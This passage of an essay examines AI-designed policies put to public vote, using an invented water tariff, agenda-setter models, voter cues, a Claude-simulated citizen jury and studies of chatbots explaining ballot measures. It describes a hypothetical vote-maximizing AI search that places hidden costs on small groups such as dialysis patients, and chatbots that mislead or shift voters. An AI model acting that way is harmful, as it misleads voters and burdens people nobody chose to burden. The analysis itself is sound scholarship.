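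In the main experiments, the machine's first drafts weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to the minority's numbers. After the criticisms, it gave those opinions a weight of 36 percent, although minorities made up only 29 percent of members on average. Agreement within the groups, on one measure, also rose by about eight percentage points, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. A further trial with 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, had similar results.

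For the water tariff, being able to criticize a draft may matter more than the 56 percent. A nurse in one of these groups could have written that dialysis runs all night, and the next draft might have included an exemption. But the machine doesn't check facts, so the next draft might equally have included a false claim about leaks.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that such results would carry over to real politics. A statement may win broad approval because it is vague enough to hide a disagreement. The participants had little at stake and came prepared to compromise, but in a real dispute people would soon sort the machine's proposals by party. Lazar and Manuali also don't think that democracies are short of proposals.

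Their most important objection is that people on the losing side need to see why they should accept the result. People who lose a majority vote can see this, because everyone can understand the procedure. But if a language model combines everyone's opinions into a verdict, nobody can inspect or reliably repeat the process, or rule out tampering. They conclude that language models are "too opaque to provide a legitimate democratic decision procedure," though they see a role for the models in informal public debate.

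*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the Habermas Machine, concedes that opacity can undermine the legitimacy of the machine's output, but argues that part of the system can be inspected, since a known voting formula combines the predicted rankings. The predictions are harder to defend, and they may be less accurate for people who express themselves less clearly or write in nonstandard English.

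The objection is persuasive against a machine whose verdict is final, but it partly supports a referendum on an AI's proposal, because there the AI drafts the policy and an ordinary majority vote decides whether to adopt it. The members of Tessler's groups also had a finished text in front of them when they made their final choice, as voters do in version 1 of the tariff. The objection applies again in version 3, where the model keeps setting prices after the vote.

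### How far the game is from a referendum

After each group in the sharing game voted, a random draw determined which rule it would play under, with odds that matched the votes. If three players voted for the AI's rule and one for its rival, the rival still had a 25 percent chance. This gave players no reason to vote tactically, but it also meant that the majority's choice did not automatically apply in a divided group. The 55 percent in the closest contest is a count of preferences across hundreds of small groups. The question that matters for the tariff, whether the other 45 percent had a duty to comply, did not arise in the game.

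The stakes were also low. Participants earned up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and the rule they voted for lasted four rounds. They had volunteered and could leave if they disliked the game. The rule did not make anyone ill or put them in debt, and it could not cause harm that appeared a year later. Koster and colleagues deny that their results support government by AI, and want people to make the final decision on whether to use any such rule. They add that players might have voted differently if they had known which referee was human. Survey experiments can address that question about attitudes more directly.

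### Trying a policy before the vote

A city could most usefully copy the twenty rounds before the vote. Stockholm did something similar in 2006, when it charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city for about seven months, stopped, and then held a referendum. Most residents had opposed the charge before the trial, but a narrow majority voted to keep it. Edinburgh voted on a road charge the year before without a trial, and about three-quarters of voters rejected it. The two cities differed in many ways, so the comparison proves little. People in Stockholm may also simply have got used to the charge, but they had at least paid it and seen the traffic under it before they voted.

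The cheapest way to test the water tariff would be to show each household what it would have owed under the new price, on every bill for a year before the vote. Households would keep paying the old price during that year. This works even for version 3, since the city can run the model without being able to explain it. A dialysis patient would see the penalty on the first bill, months before the referendum, without having to pay it.

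Imaginary bills do not show how people would react to real ones. In the sharing game, the "rational" AI's rule failed because the rich player responded by giving less. Some households might respond to the tariff by fixing leaks, and others by drilling wells. To find out, the city would have to charge some people the new prices, and a small trial could easily miss dialysis patients. If the city picked 1,000 of its 200,000 households at random, the chance of including none of the 120 with a dialysis machine would be about 55 percent. With 5,000 households, it would fall to about 5 percent. The city could recruit patients deliberately, but only if it thought to do so. The trial would also have to include a dry summer, when a tariff that worked in a wet spring might fail.

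Voters learn from experience mainly how a policy affects them. If residents vote as the players did, largely on their own gains, nearly all of them will base their vote on an unremarkable bill. Even if two voters in every dialysis household switched from yes to no, only 240 votes would change, far short of the 7,201 needed to defeat the tariff. Research on risky choices has also found that people who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. The city would therefore need to publish the imaginary bills by type of household, without names, so that the teacher could see what patients would pay. Residents would then have something like the players' view of one another's payouts.

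Voters can learn from a trial how a policy will work only if the policy stays the same afterward. Koster and colleagues froze their network before anyone voted on it, and because it had no memory, it applied the same rule in the tenth round as in the first. In version 4, the first retraining would have made a full year of imaginary bills useless as a guide to future bills. The city could also freeze its model, or it could run imaginary bills again after each retraining and let residents reject the new model before the city uses it to charge anyone.

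## Who sets the goal, the options and the default

A year of imaginary bills could show residents what the tariff does, but they would still be voting between this tariff and whatever the city does if they reject it. A yes vote shows that most voters preferred the tariff to that alternative, but not that they preferred it to other tariffs the city could have offered, such as the same one without the night penalty.

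The agenda setter decides which proposal goes to the vote and what happens if it fails. This role is awkward for anyone who defends majority rule as a way of giving people equal influence. In the invented city, 180,000 people cast one vote each, but only a handful of people had any say over what was on the ballot.

### The power to make the only offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models how much a proposer gains from choosing what goes to a vote. In the model, a public body that wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a default takes effect, such as last year's budget.

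Suppose the city spends 40 million dollars a year on its water system and the water board wants to spend 100 million. The median voter wants 60 million, and as many voters want more than that as want less. Suppose also that preferences are symmetric, so that someone who wants 60 dislikes 50 and 70 equally. The median voter then prefers any budget between 40 and 80 to the present 40. So does everyone who wants more than 60, and together they form a majority. The board therefore proposes just under 80 and wins.

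In general, a budget passes if it is above the default and below

2 × (what the median voter wants) − default

If the default is 20, the limit rises to 2 × 60 − 20 = 100, and the board gets almost everything it wants. If the default is 60, no increase can pass. A worse default therefore helps the setter. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a replacement even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

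They also derived a prediction for Oregon, where a school district that lost a budget vote fell back on an amount calculated from its spending around 1916. Districts that spent little at that time had a very low default, often zero, so they should have ended up with larger budgets. Their later statistical work supported the prediction.

The ballot text might provide that the city will shut off the water every night from eleven to five if voters reject the tariff. A dialysis patient who knew exactly what the penalty would cost might then vote yes, because a huge bill is better than no water. The council could hardly cite that vote as evidence that the patient found the penalty acceptable. If the reservoirs really would run dry without a new tariff, the council is only reporting a fact, but it should then have to show that nightly shutoffs are the only alternative.

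### What a search for votes would propose

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows what voters want. A real board has to guess, so it leaves a margin for error. Suppose the default is 40 and the median voter wants 60, but the board knows only that the median voter wants something between 50 and 70. The largest budget sure to pass is then just under 60, which happens to be almost exactly what the median voter wants. If an AI system could predict the median precisely, the board could safely ask for just under 80, and voters would lose the protection that the board's uncertainty had given them.

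The result also depends on what the AI is searching for. Suppose voters' preferred budgets are spread evenly from 20 to 100, and the default is 40.

| The AI's goal | Its proposal | Yes vote against the default | Share of votes against a rival budget of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many yes votes as possible | 41 | 74% | 38% |
| The largest budget that will pass | 79 | 51% | 38% |
| A budget that no rival can beat | 60 | 62.5% | |

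All three proposals pass, and the one with the largest majority changes almost nothing. Almost everyone who opposes a budget of 41 wants spending frozen or cut. But 62 percent of residents would prefer 60 to 41, so the 74 percent vote for 41 doesn't prove that the council found what residents wanted. Koster and colleagues also trained their AI on predicted votes, but against a strong rival rule, so its victories are more informative than a victory over a weak default.

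Selecting proposals for their predicted votes also makes the vote weaker evidence that the chosen proposal is good. A search through a million tariffs for those likely to win the most votes will tend to find ones whose benefits people notice and whose costs they overlook.

### Dividing the costs

A budget is a single number, but a tariff also determines who pays, and majority votes are much less predictable on that question. Suppose three groups of equal size have 100 to divide, and each group votes for whatever gives it more. Any split can be defeated by a proposal that takes the share of one group that receives something and gives half of it to each of the other two, who then outvote the loser two to one. The result is a majority cycle, in which every option loses to some other option.

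An agenda setter can exploit this by choosing which votes to hold, and in what order:

| Vote | Winning proposal (A, B, C) | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34, 33, 33 | |
| 1 | 50, 50, 0 | A and B |
| 2 | 98, 1, 1 | A and C |
| 3 | 20, 20, 20 | B and C |

Two-thirds of the voters approved every step, yet everyone has less than at the start and 40 has gone to waste.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved under fairly weak assumptions about voters' preferences that when policies differ in more than one respect, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. He also points out that the chain can end at a policy that is worse for everybody than another available one.

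The voters in the table are shortsighted, and group A in particular should have seen the third vote coming. But looking ahead may not protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models legislators who do look ahead, facing a setter who can keep making new proposals. The setter still gets its favorite outcome, whatever the initial default. This result also holds when the legislators are deciding how to divide money.

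Other theorists think the danger is smaller in practice. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller show that leading voters toward the center of opinion is much easier than leading them away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. This is reassuring for budgets and other policies on which people hold more or less moderate positions. The center is less clear when the question is which households pay.

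The city holds only one vote on its tariff, so nobody can lead voters through a long chain of votes. But one vote is enough to shift costs onto groups too small to affect the result. Suppose the penalty costs each of the 120 dialysis households 3,000 dollars a year. That would raise 360,000 dollars and cut every other household's bill by about 1.80 dollars a year. Nobody would vote for a tariff to save 1.80 dollars. But suppose the search finds 50 groups of this size, each with an unusual pattern of water use. Then 6,000 households pay an extra 18 million dollars a year in total, and the other 194,000 save about 93 dollars each. The households that pay more have at most 12,000 votes, less than 7 percent of those cast.

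An AI system that scored tariffs by predicted votes would rate this one highly. It would not need data showing what the 50 groups had in common, or that one of them was on dialysis.

### The people behind the options

Saying that the AI designed the tariff leaves out several human decisions. In the invented city, an engineer at the water company wrote the score that the search maximized. Somebody chose ten years of meter readings as the data, including leak labels from billing staff who did not know about home dialysis. The search returned 30 tariffs with nearly identical scores. Nine had no night penalty, but a manager picked one of the 21 that did. The council's lawyer worded the question as "Shall the city adopt the new tariff to protect its reservoirs?" None of these people had been elected, and each had more influence over the bills than any voter did.

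In an initiative, the sponsors make such choices. Romer and Rosenthal think their model also suits California's initiatives, because getting a competing proposal onto the ballot is expensive. In *Busy Voters*, Lupia (1992) examines when initiatives serve the majority and when they serve well-organized minorities. The voters in Lupia's model know the present policy better than the proposed one and are unsure what the setter wants, but they may have credible endorsements to go by. Californians who voted on cash bail in 2020 could at least find out that the bail industry had forced the vote. Knowing who sponsored an AI-designed measure may help voters less, because the score the AI maximized may differ from what the sponsor says it wants, or even from what the sponsor thinks it asked for.

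A defender of the tariff can reply that human drafters have always had this power. Councils time their proposals, consultants test wording on focus groups, and lobbyists know whose taxes can safely go up. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, accepts that any political process with voting involves some agenda control, and also calls the model's assumptions restrictive. So the fact that somebody chose the options is not, by itself, an objection specific to AI.

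Greater search power still makes a difference, because a human drafter might know of three or four groups that can be made to pay without endangering the vote, while a search through the meter data might find all 50. A consultant who deliberately put costs on dialysis patients would know it, and so might a colleague, who could object or call a journalist, but when a search does the same thing, possibly nobody knows. This argument so far rests on models and invented numbers, and predicting a city's votes is much harder than predicting those of four players in a game.

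Better search can also weaken the setter. Romer and Rosenthal trace the setter's power to the difficulty of proposing alternatives, and AI makes alternatives easy to design. A residents' association with the meter data and a good model could produce a competing tariff in a few days. Without the data it could do very little, so a city that wants competition has to share the data while protecting households' identities.

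### Many reforms, one answer

Setters also decide which measures voters must accept or reject together. Suppose there are three groups, and each of three measures benefits a different group by 5 and harms the other two by 2 each. Voted on separately, each measure loses two to one. Together they leave every group better off by 1, so the package passes unanimously. Bundling can therefore be a reasonable way to compromise. But a setter can also take a measure that benefits everyone by 4 and attach a clause that harms everyone by 3.

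Bangladesh held a referendum on a package of constitutional reforms on February 12, 2026, the same day as its parliamentary election. After Sheikh Hasina's government fell in 2024, an interim government under Muhammad Yunus had negotiated the July Charter, a list of reforms, with most parties. Voters cast a single yes-or-no vote on an order to carry out the charter and on four proposals. One dealt with caretaker governments and the election commission. Another would create a 100-member upper house, with seats allocated by each party's share of the vote. The other two were 30 reforms that the parties had supposedly agreed on and any other reforms that parties had committed to.

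In *Bangladesh's Referendum and Reforms* (2026), the lawyer Sara Hossain finds that the items identified only 19 of the Charter's 47 constitutional proposals. It is unclear which of the other 28 a yes vote endorsed.

According to an unnamed source in Prothom Alo's *July Charter*, officials meant to fit all 18 disputed proposals into three or four questions, and might leave some out if that proved impractical. The default added to the pressure on voters, because a no vote would effectively have ended the reform process, as Ahmed explains in *Referendum*. A voter who wanted independent courts but no upper house had to accept both or risk getting neither.

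BSS's *EC publishes amended gazette on referendum results* (2026) reports an amended official count of 47.2 million yes votes, 22.0 million no votes and 7.4 million rejected ballots. The yes votes were 68 percent of the valid votes, or 62 percent of all ballots. The Commonwealth's *Bangladesh 2026 elections a ‘democratic milestone’* reports that election observers found the public knew little about the referendum's substance.

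The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), which won the election with a two-thirds majority, accepts three and a half of the four items, its law minister says. The other half is about how to choose the upper house, where the BNP wants seats to reflect each party's share of members of parliament. Naya Diganta's *গণভোটে ‘সাড়ে ৩ প্রশ্ন’ নিয়ে দ্বিমত নেই, সমস্যা বাকি অর্ধেক নিয়ে* reports the minister's argument that the Charter lets a party follow its own version if it recorded an objection, put it in its manifesto and won. On a single day, voters therefore approved a package with one kind of upper house and gave power to a party that had promised another, so neither result shows what the majority thought about upper houses.

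*Does a referendum mandate mean unlimited authority?* (The Daily Star, 2026) calls the vote a "powerful but structured act of authorisation." Nine months later, politicians still disagreed about what it had authorized. Imran Hossain (2026), in *Who has the mandate to change Bangladesh’s Constitution*, reports that the government wanted to amend the constitution through parliament, while the main opposition alliance wanted a separate reform council to do it. On December 1 the law minister called the interim government's referendum ordinance illegal, according to *Interim govt’s referendum ordinance was 'beyond legal authority', says law minister* (2026). The minister also asked why voters had not faced one question about implementing the Charter. A single question would have been easier to read, but it would have bundled even more together.

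The water tariff is a bundle too. A nurse who likes every line of the price table except the night penalty can't reject that line alone. Rules against bundling would not help, because they usually require only that the parts of a measure belong together, as water prices do. Version 3 is the most extreme case, since a single yes vote covers the prices of 200,000 households.

### Rival proposals and other remedies

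A competing proposal would end the board's monopoly on the ballot. If someone put a budget of 60 beside the board's 79, a majority would choose 60. The competing proposal has to come from someone independent of the board, because a board that controlled both options could offer 79 and 95.

In Switzerland, when citizens propose a constitutional amendment, parliament can put a counterproposal on the same ballot. Voters may approve both and mark which one they prefer in case both pass. Before 1987 they could not approve both, so a majority that wanted change could split its vote and lose. If 40 percent wanted no change and the rest split evenly between the two proposals, each proposal would get 30 percent and both would fail.

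The council proposes the tariff, so residents would need the right to put a counterproposal to a vote. The canton of Bern gives its citizens a right of this kind against laws passed by the cantonal parliament. A patients' group could then submit the same tariff with an exemption for medical equipment. The exemption would cost other households less than two dollars a year, and the group's version might well win, but somebody has to notice the problem in time. Version 3 has no line to amend, although the group could propose a limit on what the model may charge.

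Majority cycles can still occur when voters choose among rival designs. If three tariffs each favor a different pair of groups, each may lose to one of the others, and the winner then depends on the counting method. And if the designers all compete for votes, their tariffs may all put costs on the same small groups.

The council could also publish the AI's objective so that others could rerun the search with different weights and see whether the night penalty disappears. A company that publishes its objective after the search could have tried twenty objectives and kept the one that produced the tariff it wanted. Publishing the objective before the search prevents this, but the company could still choose among tariffs with nearly equal scores unless it also had to publish the runners-up.

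A separate vote on goals, held before anyone designs a tariff, works best when the goal is a single number. The city could ask every voter to write down the largest percentage increase that any household should face, and adopt the median answer. If people prefer numbers closer to their own, no other number would beat the median in a majority vote. Voters also gain nothing by exaggerating, because an answer of zero moves the median no more than any other answer below it. A cap of 20 percent, for example, would have protected the dialysis patients in all four versions, even if no voter had thought of them.

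Voting cycles can return when voters have to trade off several goals, such as separate caps for families, gardens and businesses. Whoever drafts the question about goals also sets the agenda. The majority could still choose a cap so high that it protects nobody.

People who worry about opaque policies often want them to expire unless voters renew them. Romer and Rosenthal's discussion of budgets that drop to zero without fresh approval suggests that if the tariff expired and left the city with no way to charge for water, the council could get voters to approve almost any replacement. Falling back on the last tariff that voters approved is safer. In version 4, the city would have to keep a copy of the model that residents voted on. Otherwise the default at the next vote would be whatever the water company's latest retraining had produced.

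## What voters understand of complex measures

Voters have to judge the measures on the ballot, whoever sets the agenda. To judge the water tariff, a resident might need to know its text, its likely effects, or whom to trust about it. The dialysis penalty in version 1 showed that the text alone is not enough. Knowing the effects would be enough, but most people would need weeks to work them out. They could find out in a few seconds that a patients' association opposes the tariff.

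The association's opposition is a cue, a simple signal that voters use in place of detailed knowledge. In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), the political scientist Arthur Lupia defines voters as competent if they make the same choice they would have made with more information. A resident who has never looked at the tariff meets this standard if they vote as they would have after a month of study. Lafont also accepts this lack of information in people who follow a group with similar priorities. But in version 4 the cue has no detailed knowledge to replace, because no amount of study before the vote would have revealed the penalty.

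### Five insurance measures at once

The best-known evidence for cues comes from California in November 1988, when five of the 29 propositions on the state ballot were about insurance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, the insurance industry sponsored two of the five, trial lawyers sponsored one, a state assemblyman and an insurance executive jointly sponsored one, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sponsored one. The campaigns spent more than $80 million, and insurers channeled some of their money through groups that looked like consumer organizations.

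Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. The voters reported how they had voted and what position they thought the insurance industry took on each measure. They also answered questions about what the measures would do, such as which ones gave discounts to good drivers. The table shows, in percentage points, how the votes of three groups differed from those of the best-informed voters, who scored well on the questions and knew the industry's position.

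| Measure and sponsor | Knew little, but knew the industry's position | Knew little, and not the position | Knew a lot, but not the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, trial lawyers | 0.5 | 27.8 | 20.0 |
| 101, assemblyman and insurance executive | 2.4 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| 103, Nader | 0.6 | 49.4 | 12.9 |
| 104, insurers | 0.0 | 17.8 | 8.7 |
| 106, insurers | 2.0 | 34.8 | 26.4 |

People who knew almost nothing except where the insurers stood voted almost exactly like the best informed. On every measure, they came closer to the best informed than did voters who scored well on the contents but didn't know the insurers' position (last column).

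The knowledge score was flawed, however, because it gave credit for leaving a wrong answer unmarked. Someone who skipped every question could score 13 out of 20, when 10 counted as well informed. The pattern is less tidy but still holds if the score counts only the answers people marked and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Cue users are then 3 to 8 points from the best informed, and people with neither kind of knowledge are 11 to 36 points away.

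### Did the votes match what people wanted?

Lupia compared voters with one another, which doesn't show that any of them voted for what they wanted. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tried to test whether voters did in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, using a 2008 exit poll of 1,002 voters in San Diego. They asked about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview, voters said whether they favored a substantial increase in renewable power even if it meant higher bills. Later they answered two factual questions about the measure, said how they had voted, and said what position the gas and electric companies had taken.

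Only 2.4 percent got all three answers right. As in Lupia's study, people who knew the companies' position voted much like people who knew the facts. But both groups also voted much like people who knew neither. Of all voters, 26.4 percent voted against their own stated preference, and this was no less common among those who knew the facts or the companies' position.

The mismatches were also mostly no votes from people who favored renewable power. Of that group, 35.7 percent voted no, while 12.5 percent of those who didn't favor it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues suspect a "defensive no," in which people who are unsure about a complicated measure vote to keep what they have.

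Some of these apparent mistakes were probably sensible votes. Several environmental groups opposed Proposition 7 because they thought it was badly drafted, so a well-informed supporter of renewable power had good reason to reject it. Burnett and colleagues consider this possibility, and reply that if voting no was correct, then everyone who favored renewable power and voted yes was mistaken, which still counts against voters' competence. The utilities' opposition was also harder to interpret than the insurers', because it could mean either that the measure threatened their profits or that it would raise bills.

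### When a cue is worth following

Lupia's 2004 work also describes a model, developed with Mathew McCubbins, of when people should believe a cue. A speaker tells a voter that a proposal is better or worse than the status quo, and may be lying. Without outside checks, the voter should listen only if the speaker probably shares the voter's interests and may know something the voter doesn't. Suppose the speaker knows the answer, tells the truth to people with the same interests, and lies to everyone else. If there is a 90 percent chance that the speaker shares the voter's interests, the advice is right 90 percent of the time. If the chance is 50 percent, the advice is no more accurate than a coin toss.

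Three outside forces can make up for a lack of trust in a speaker: a penalty for lying, the chance of being checked, and having to give something up to speak. If a checker corrects the speaker 80 percent of the time, advice from a speaker who is right half the time becomes right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 percent of the time. Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly, with advice from someone who might gain from misleading them. Advice helped when the penalties or checks were strong enough, and otherwise it generally didn't.

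They also ran a telephone experiment with 1,464 people, some of whom heard that a talk-show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on prisons. The host's influence depended most on whether listeners thought he knew the subject and usually agreed with them. Sharing the host's ideology mattered mainly because it led people to assume these things.

Ballot measures give voters few signals about how to vote, since they have no party label and usually no history. Kang (2003), in *Democratizing Direct Democracy*, attributes voters' confusion to this lack of signals rather than to ignorance. Lupia showed in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991) that rational voters who lack certain information can choose the outcome they like least.

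### Complexity and the no vote

The effect of complexity is hard to measure because no two ballot proposals are alike. In *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018) judged a proposal's complexity by the length of its explanation in the booklet that the Swiss government sends to every household before a national vote. The law requires the booklet to be short and balanced, so they assumed that a longer explanation meant a more complicated proposal. They counted the words for 223 proposals between 1981 and 2010 and combined the counts with surveys taken after each vote. The median explanation had about 1,500 words, and most had between 900 and 2,300.

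Moving a proposal from the simplest tenth to the most complex tenth would lower its approval by 5.6 percentage points, enough to make voters reject another 12 percent of the proposals. The water tariff won 54 percent, so a loss of that size would have defeated it.

Complexity also discourages people from voting. Many of those who abstain would have voted no, so the shift toward no would be considerably larger if they voted. Less educated people are more likely to abstain and to reject a proposal than highly educated people, and the gap is twice as large for the most complex proposals as for the simplest. People who found it hard to form an opinion were 11.5 points less likely to vote, and 4.7 points more likely to vote no if they did vote.

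One explanation is caution. Another is that complexity leads people to misjudge their own interests. Suppose a proposal would benefit 70 percent of voters, but one in five voters misjudges their own interest. The yes vote falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent. If only 30 percent would benefit, the same error rate raises the yes vote to 38 percent. Such mistakes therefore reduce support for proposals that would benefit most voters and increase it for those that wouldn't.

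Difficult wording is a separate problem from a difficult policy. Hessami and Resnjanskij cite David Magleby's study of California ballots in the 1970s, which found that understanding an average proposition required more than 17 years of formal education. In *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-off* (2011), Reilly and Richey found that more American voters skip a question when its language is harder to read.

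Voting no on policies they can't follow gives people some protection, but it may fail where they need it most. Version 1 of the tariff looks complicated because it has a long price table and pages of reasons. Version 3 can be stated in one easy sentence: "a model will set your price from your meter readings." Nobody seems to have tested whether voters are as wary of a short, opaque measure as of a long one. If they aren't, a council could make its tariff more popular by hiding the details in software.

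### Trusting a panel of ordinary people

British Columbians twice voted on an electoral system that few of them could have explained. In 2004 a Citizens' Assembly of 160 people, drawn largely by lot from the province's districts, spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended the single transferable vote by 146 to 7. Under this system, voters in districts with several seats rank the candidates, who need a quota of votes to win. In a district with four seats and 100,000 ballots, the quota is 20,001. If a candidate gets 25,000 first choices, about a fifth of each of those votes passes to the voter's next choice. Counting continues until all four seats are filled.

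In the 2005 referendum, 57.7 percent voted yes, and yes won in 77 of 79 districts. The proposal still failed, because the government had required 60 percent. Most people knew very little about the counting method, but the ballot question did mention that the Citizens' Assembly had recommended it. In *Deliberation, Information, and Trust*, Cutler, Johnston and colleagues (2008) found that learning the Assembly consisted of ordinary citizens made people more likely to support its proposal, even if they had learned little about the proposal itself.

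In Lupia's terms, this was a good cue. The members resembled the voters and had no obvious stake in the outcome, so they probably shared the voters' interests. After a year of study, they also knew far more than the voters did. They could explain their reasoning, and any mathematician could check the counting rule.

Four years later, nearly the same proposal won only 39 percent. The ballot named the Assembly again, but its work was no longer news, and both sides now had public money for their campaigns. Voters could also see maps of the large new districts. Public anger at the old system, which had given one party 77 of 79 seats in 2001, had probably cooled. These explanations are hard to separate, but under any of them, trust in the Assembly was not enough to win the second vote.

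Oregon introduced a smaller and cheaper version of this idea in 2010. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen randomly selected residents spend several days questioning the supporters and opponents of a ballot measure, as well as independent experts. They then write a page of findings and arguments for the voters' pamphlet. One of the first panels opposed a measure for longer prison sentences by 21 to 3. In a survey experiment, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure. But 57 percent of the state's voters approved it, and many of them had never heard of the panel.

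The effects on knowledge are more encouraging. *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* (Már and Gastil, 2020) found that reading a panel's statement made people's factual beliefs about a measure more accurate, even when the facts were unwelcome to their political side. If a panel had met before the water-tariff vote and a member or witness had raised dialysis, the panel could have put a sentence about it in every household's pamphlet.

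### Juries that Claude made up

These reviews are expensive, and Oregon has not funded them consistently. Before the May 2026 election, Clay Shentrup, a Portland software engineer, tried to simulate them. According to Lookout Eugene-Springfield, a local news site, he asked Claude to assemble a demographically accurate "jury" and gave it all the information he could find on three measures and a description of how the reviews work. He submitted the results as arguments to the Lane County voters' pamphlet, which printed them.

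The simulated jurors voted 16 to 7 to let Eugene's department heads live outside the city. They voted 13 to 10 against a "bill of rights" for the county's watersheds, arguing that it would not achieve clean water. They voted 12 to 11 to repeal a package of higher gas taxes and fees, although polls suggested that voters would reject the increases overwhelmingly. Shentrup wrote that this narrow result "shows this is a harder choice than either side admits." He called the project more of a demonstration, since he had no money for a real jury.

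The printed summaries gave arguments on both sides, which readers could assess whoever had written them. The vote counts are harder to interpret because one model, Claude, wrote all 23 parts. In a vote of 23 real people, each would have weighed the evidence, and some would probably have changed their minds. A result of 12 to 11 here shows how Claude divided up its characters on one occasion and is not evidence that the choice was hard. A second run might have gone the other way.

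A simulated jury also lacks what made the real panels trustworthy. Voters in British Columbia could reason that people like them had studied the question and would have to live with the answer, but the jurors Claude simulates don't have to pay the gas tax.

### When the official summary is wrong

Most voters never read the full text of a measure, so they depend on the official summary. Researchers in Switzerland showed in 2024 that such material can change votes, and one of them called the effect "surprisingly large," according to Swissinfo's *Content of voting booklet found to often decide Swiss votes*.

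A Massachusetts case from 2026 shows how an honest summary can mislead. Ten voters proposed an initiative to cut the state income tax from 5 to 4 percent. It would also cut the tax on most long-term capital gains, because an existing law, which the initiative didn't mention, ties that rate to the rate on wages. But the attorney general's summary described lower rates on interest and dividends, and on income "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income, such as wages and salaries." A reader would conclude that the tax on capital gains would stay the same.

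In *Lewis Finfer & others vs. Attorney General & others* (2026), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled in June that the summary was significantly misleading and likely to influence voters. The attorney general had argued that the change was only an "ancillary follow-on effect." The court answered that officials need not list every consequence of a measure but must be accurate about those they address. It also found that the full text could not have corrected the mistake, since the petition doesn't mention capital gains.

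The ruling kept the initiative off the November ballot. More than 85,000 people had signed forms printed with the faulty summary and without the text. The sponsors wanted to let the attorney general revise the summary, but the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the state constitution provides no way to do so once people have signed.

By this standard, the city could probably leave dialysis out of its summary, since the penalty is one consequence among many. It could not write that the penalty "applies only to leaking pipes," which is false. In version 1, a careful lawyer could avoid this mistake by talking to a nurse. In version 3, the lawyer would have to take the water company's word for what the model does, or have someone test it. In version 4, a summary that was accurate on the day of the vote would become false at the first retraining.

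The Massachusetts mistake is also one an AI might have caught. It came from a link between two sections of the tax code, and a language model can check every such cross-reference, a task that is tedious for a person. Eight voters had to sue to establish the mistake in court.

### AI explanations of ballot measures

Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans had used a chatbot to learn about elections. California's November 2026 ballot had 14 propositions, and a correspondent tried researching them with three chatbots in Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). On the eve of the election, McQue reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that chatbots were still getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

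Chatbots that draw on reliable material do better. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built one on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 propositions. In the weeks around the election, they randomly assigned Californians to answer questions about the measures using either the chatbot or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved people's answers. Because participants had it in front of them as they answered, the result shows that the chatbot is a good way to look things up, but it is weaker evidence about what people understand when they vote.

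The Stanford team built a similar guide using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Users rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Their trust is welcome if the guide was accurate, but people might rate a fluent, mistaken guide just as highly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute studied people who used AI to find out about politics around the 2024 election. Its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes an experiment in which chatbots increased people's knowledge about as much as web searches did. The fear that chatbots simply misinform people therefore looks exaggerated, at least for topics that many people have written about. Few people will have written about a city's new water tariff, so a chatbot asked about it would have little to go on except the council's own documents.

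Explaining a measure can also change how people vote on it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people decided on four policy proposals, some of them after at least three minutes with a chatbot that could explain a proposal, give its pros and cons, or debate it. Although the chatbot was meant to help them decide, people moved toward its position by up to about five percentage points. Chatbots that argue for one side can also move voters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which six minutes with a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. The same study found large effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics, on which voters had no party label to guide them.

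Voters who ask a chatbot how to vote may get an answer that depends on which chatbot they ask and in which language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models on 48 Swiss votes, giving them the official booklets. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, regardless of the proposals' political direction, which looks like the defensive no seen in human voters. The least consistent model gave matching answers across Switzerland's languages only half the time.

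Some chatbot designers therefore avoid recommending how to vote. The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot for discussing ballot measures. One mode argues against the user's position, and another asks which values lie behind it and what would change the user's mind. Its developers are still testing whether this helps voters. For the tariff, a question like "Whose bill would worry you most?" might help more than another summary of the price table.

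### Cues about a designer with no interests

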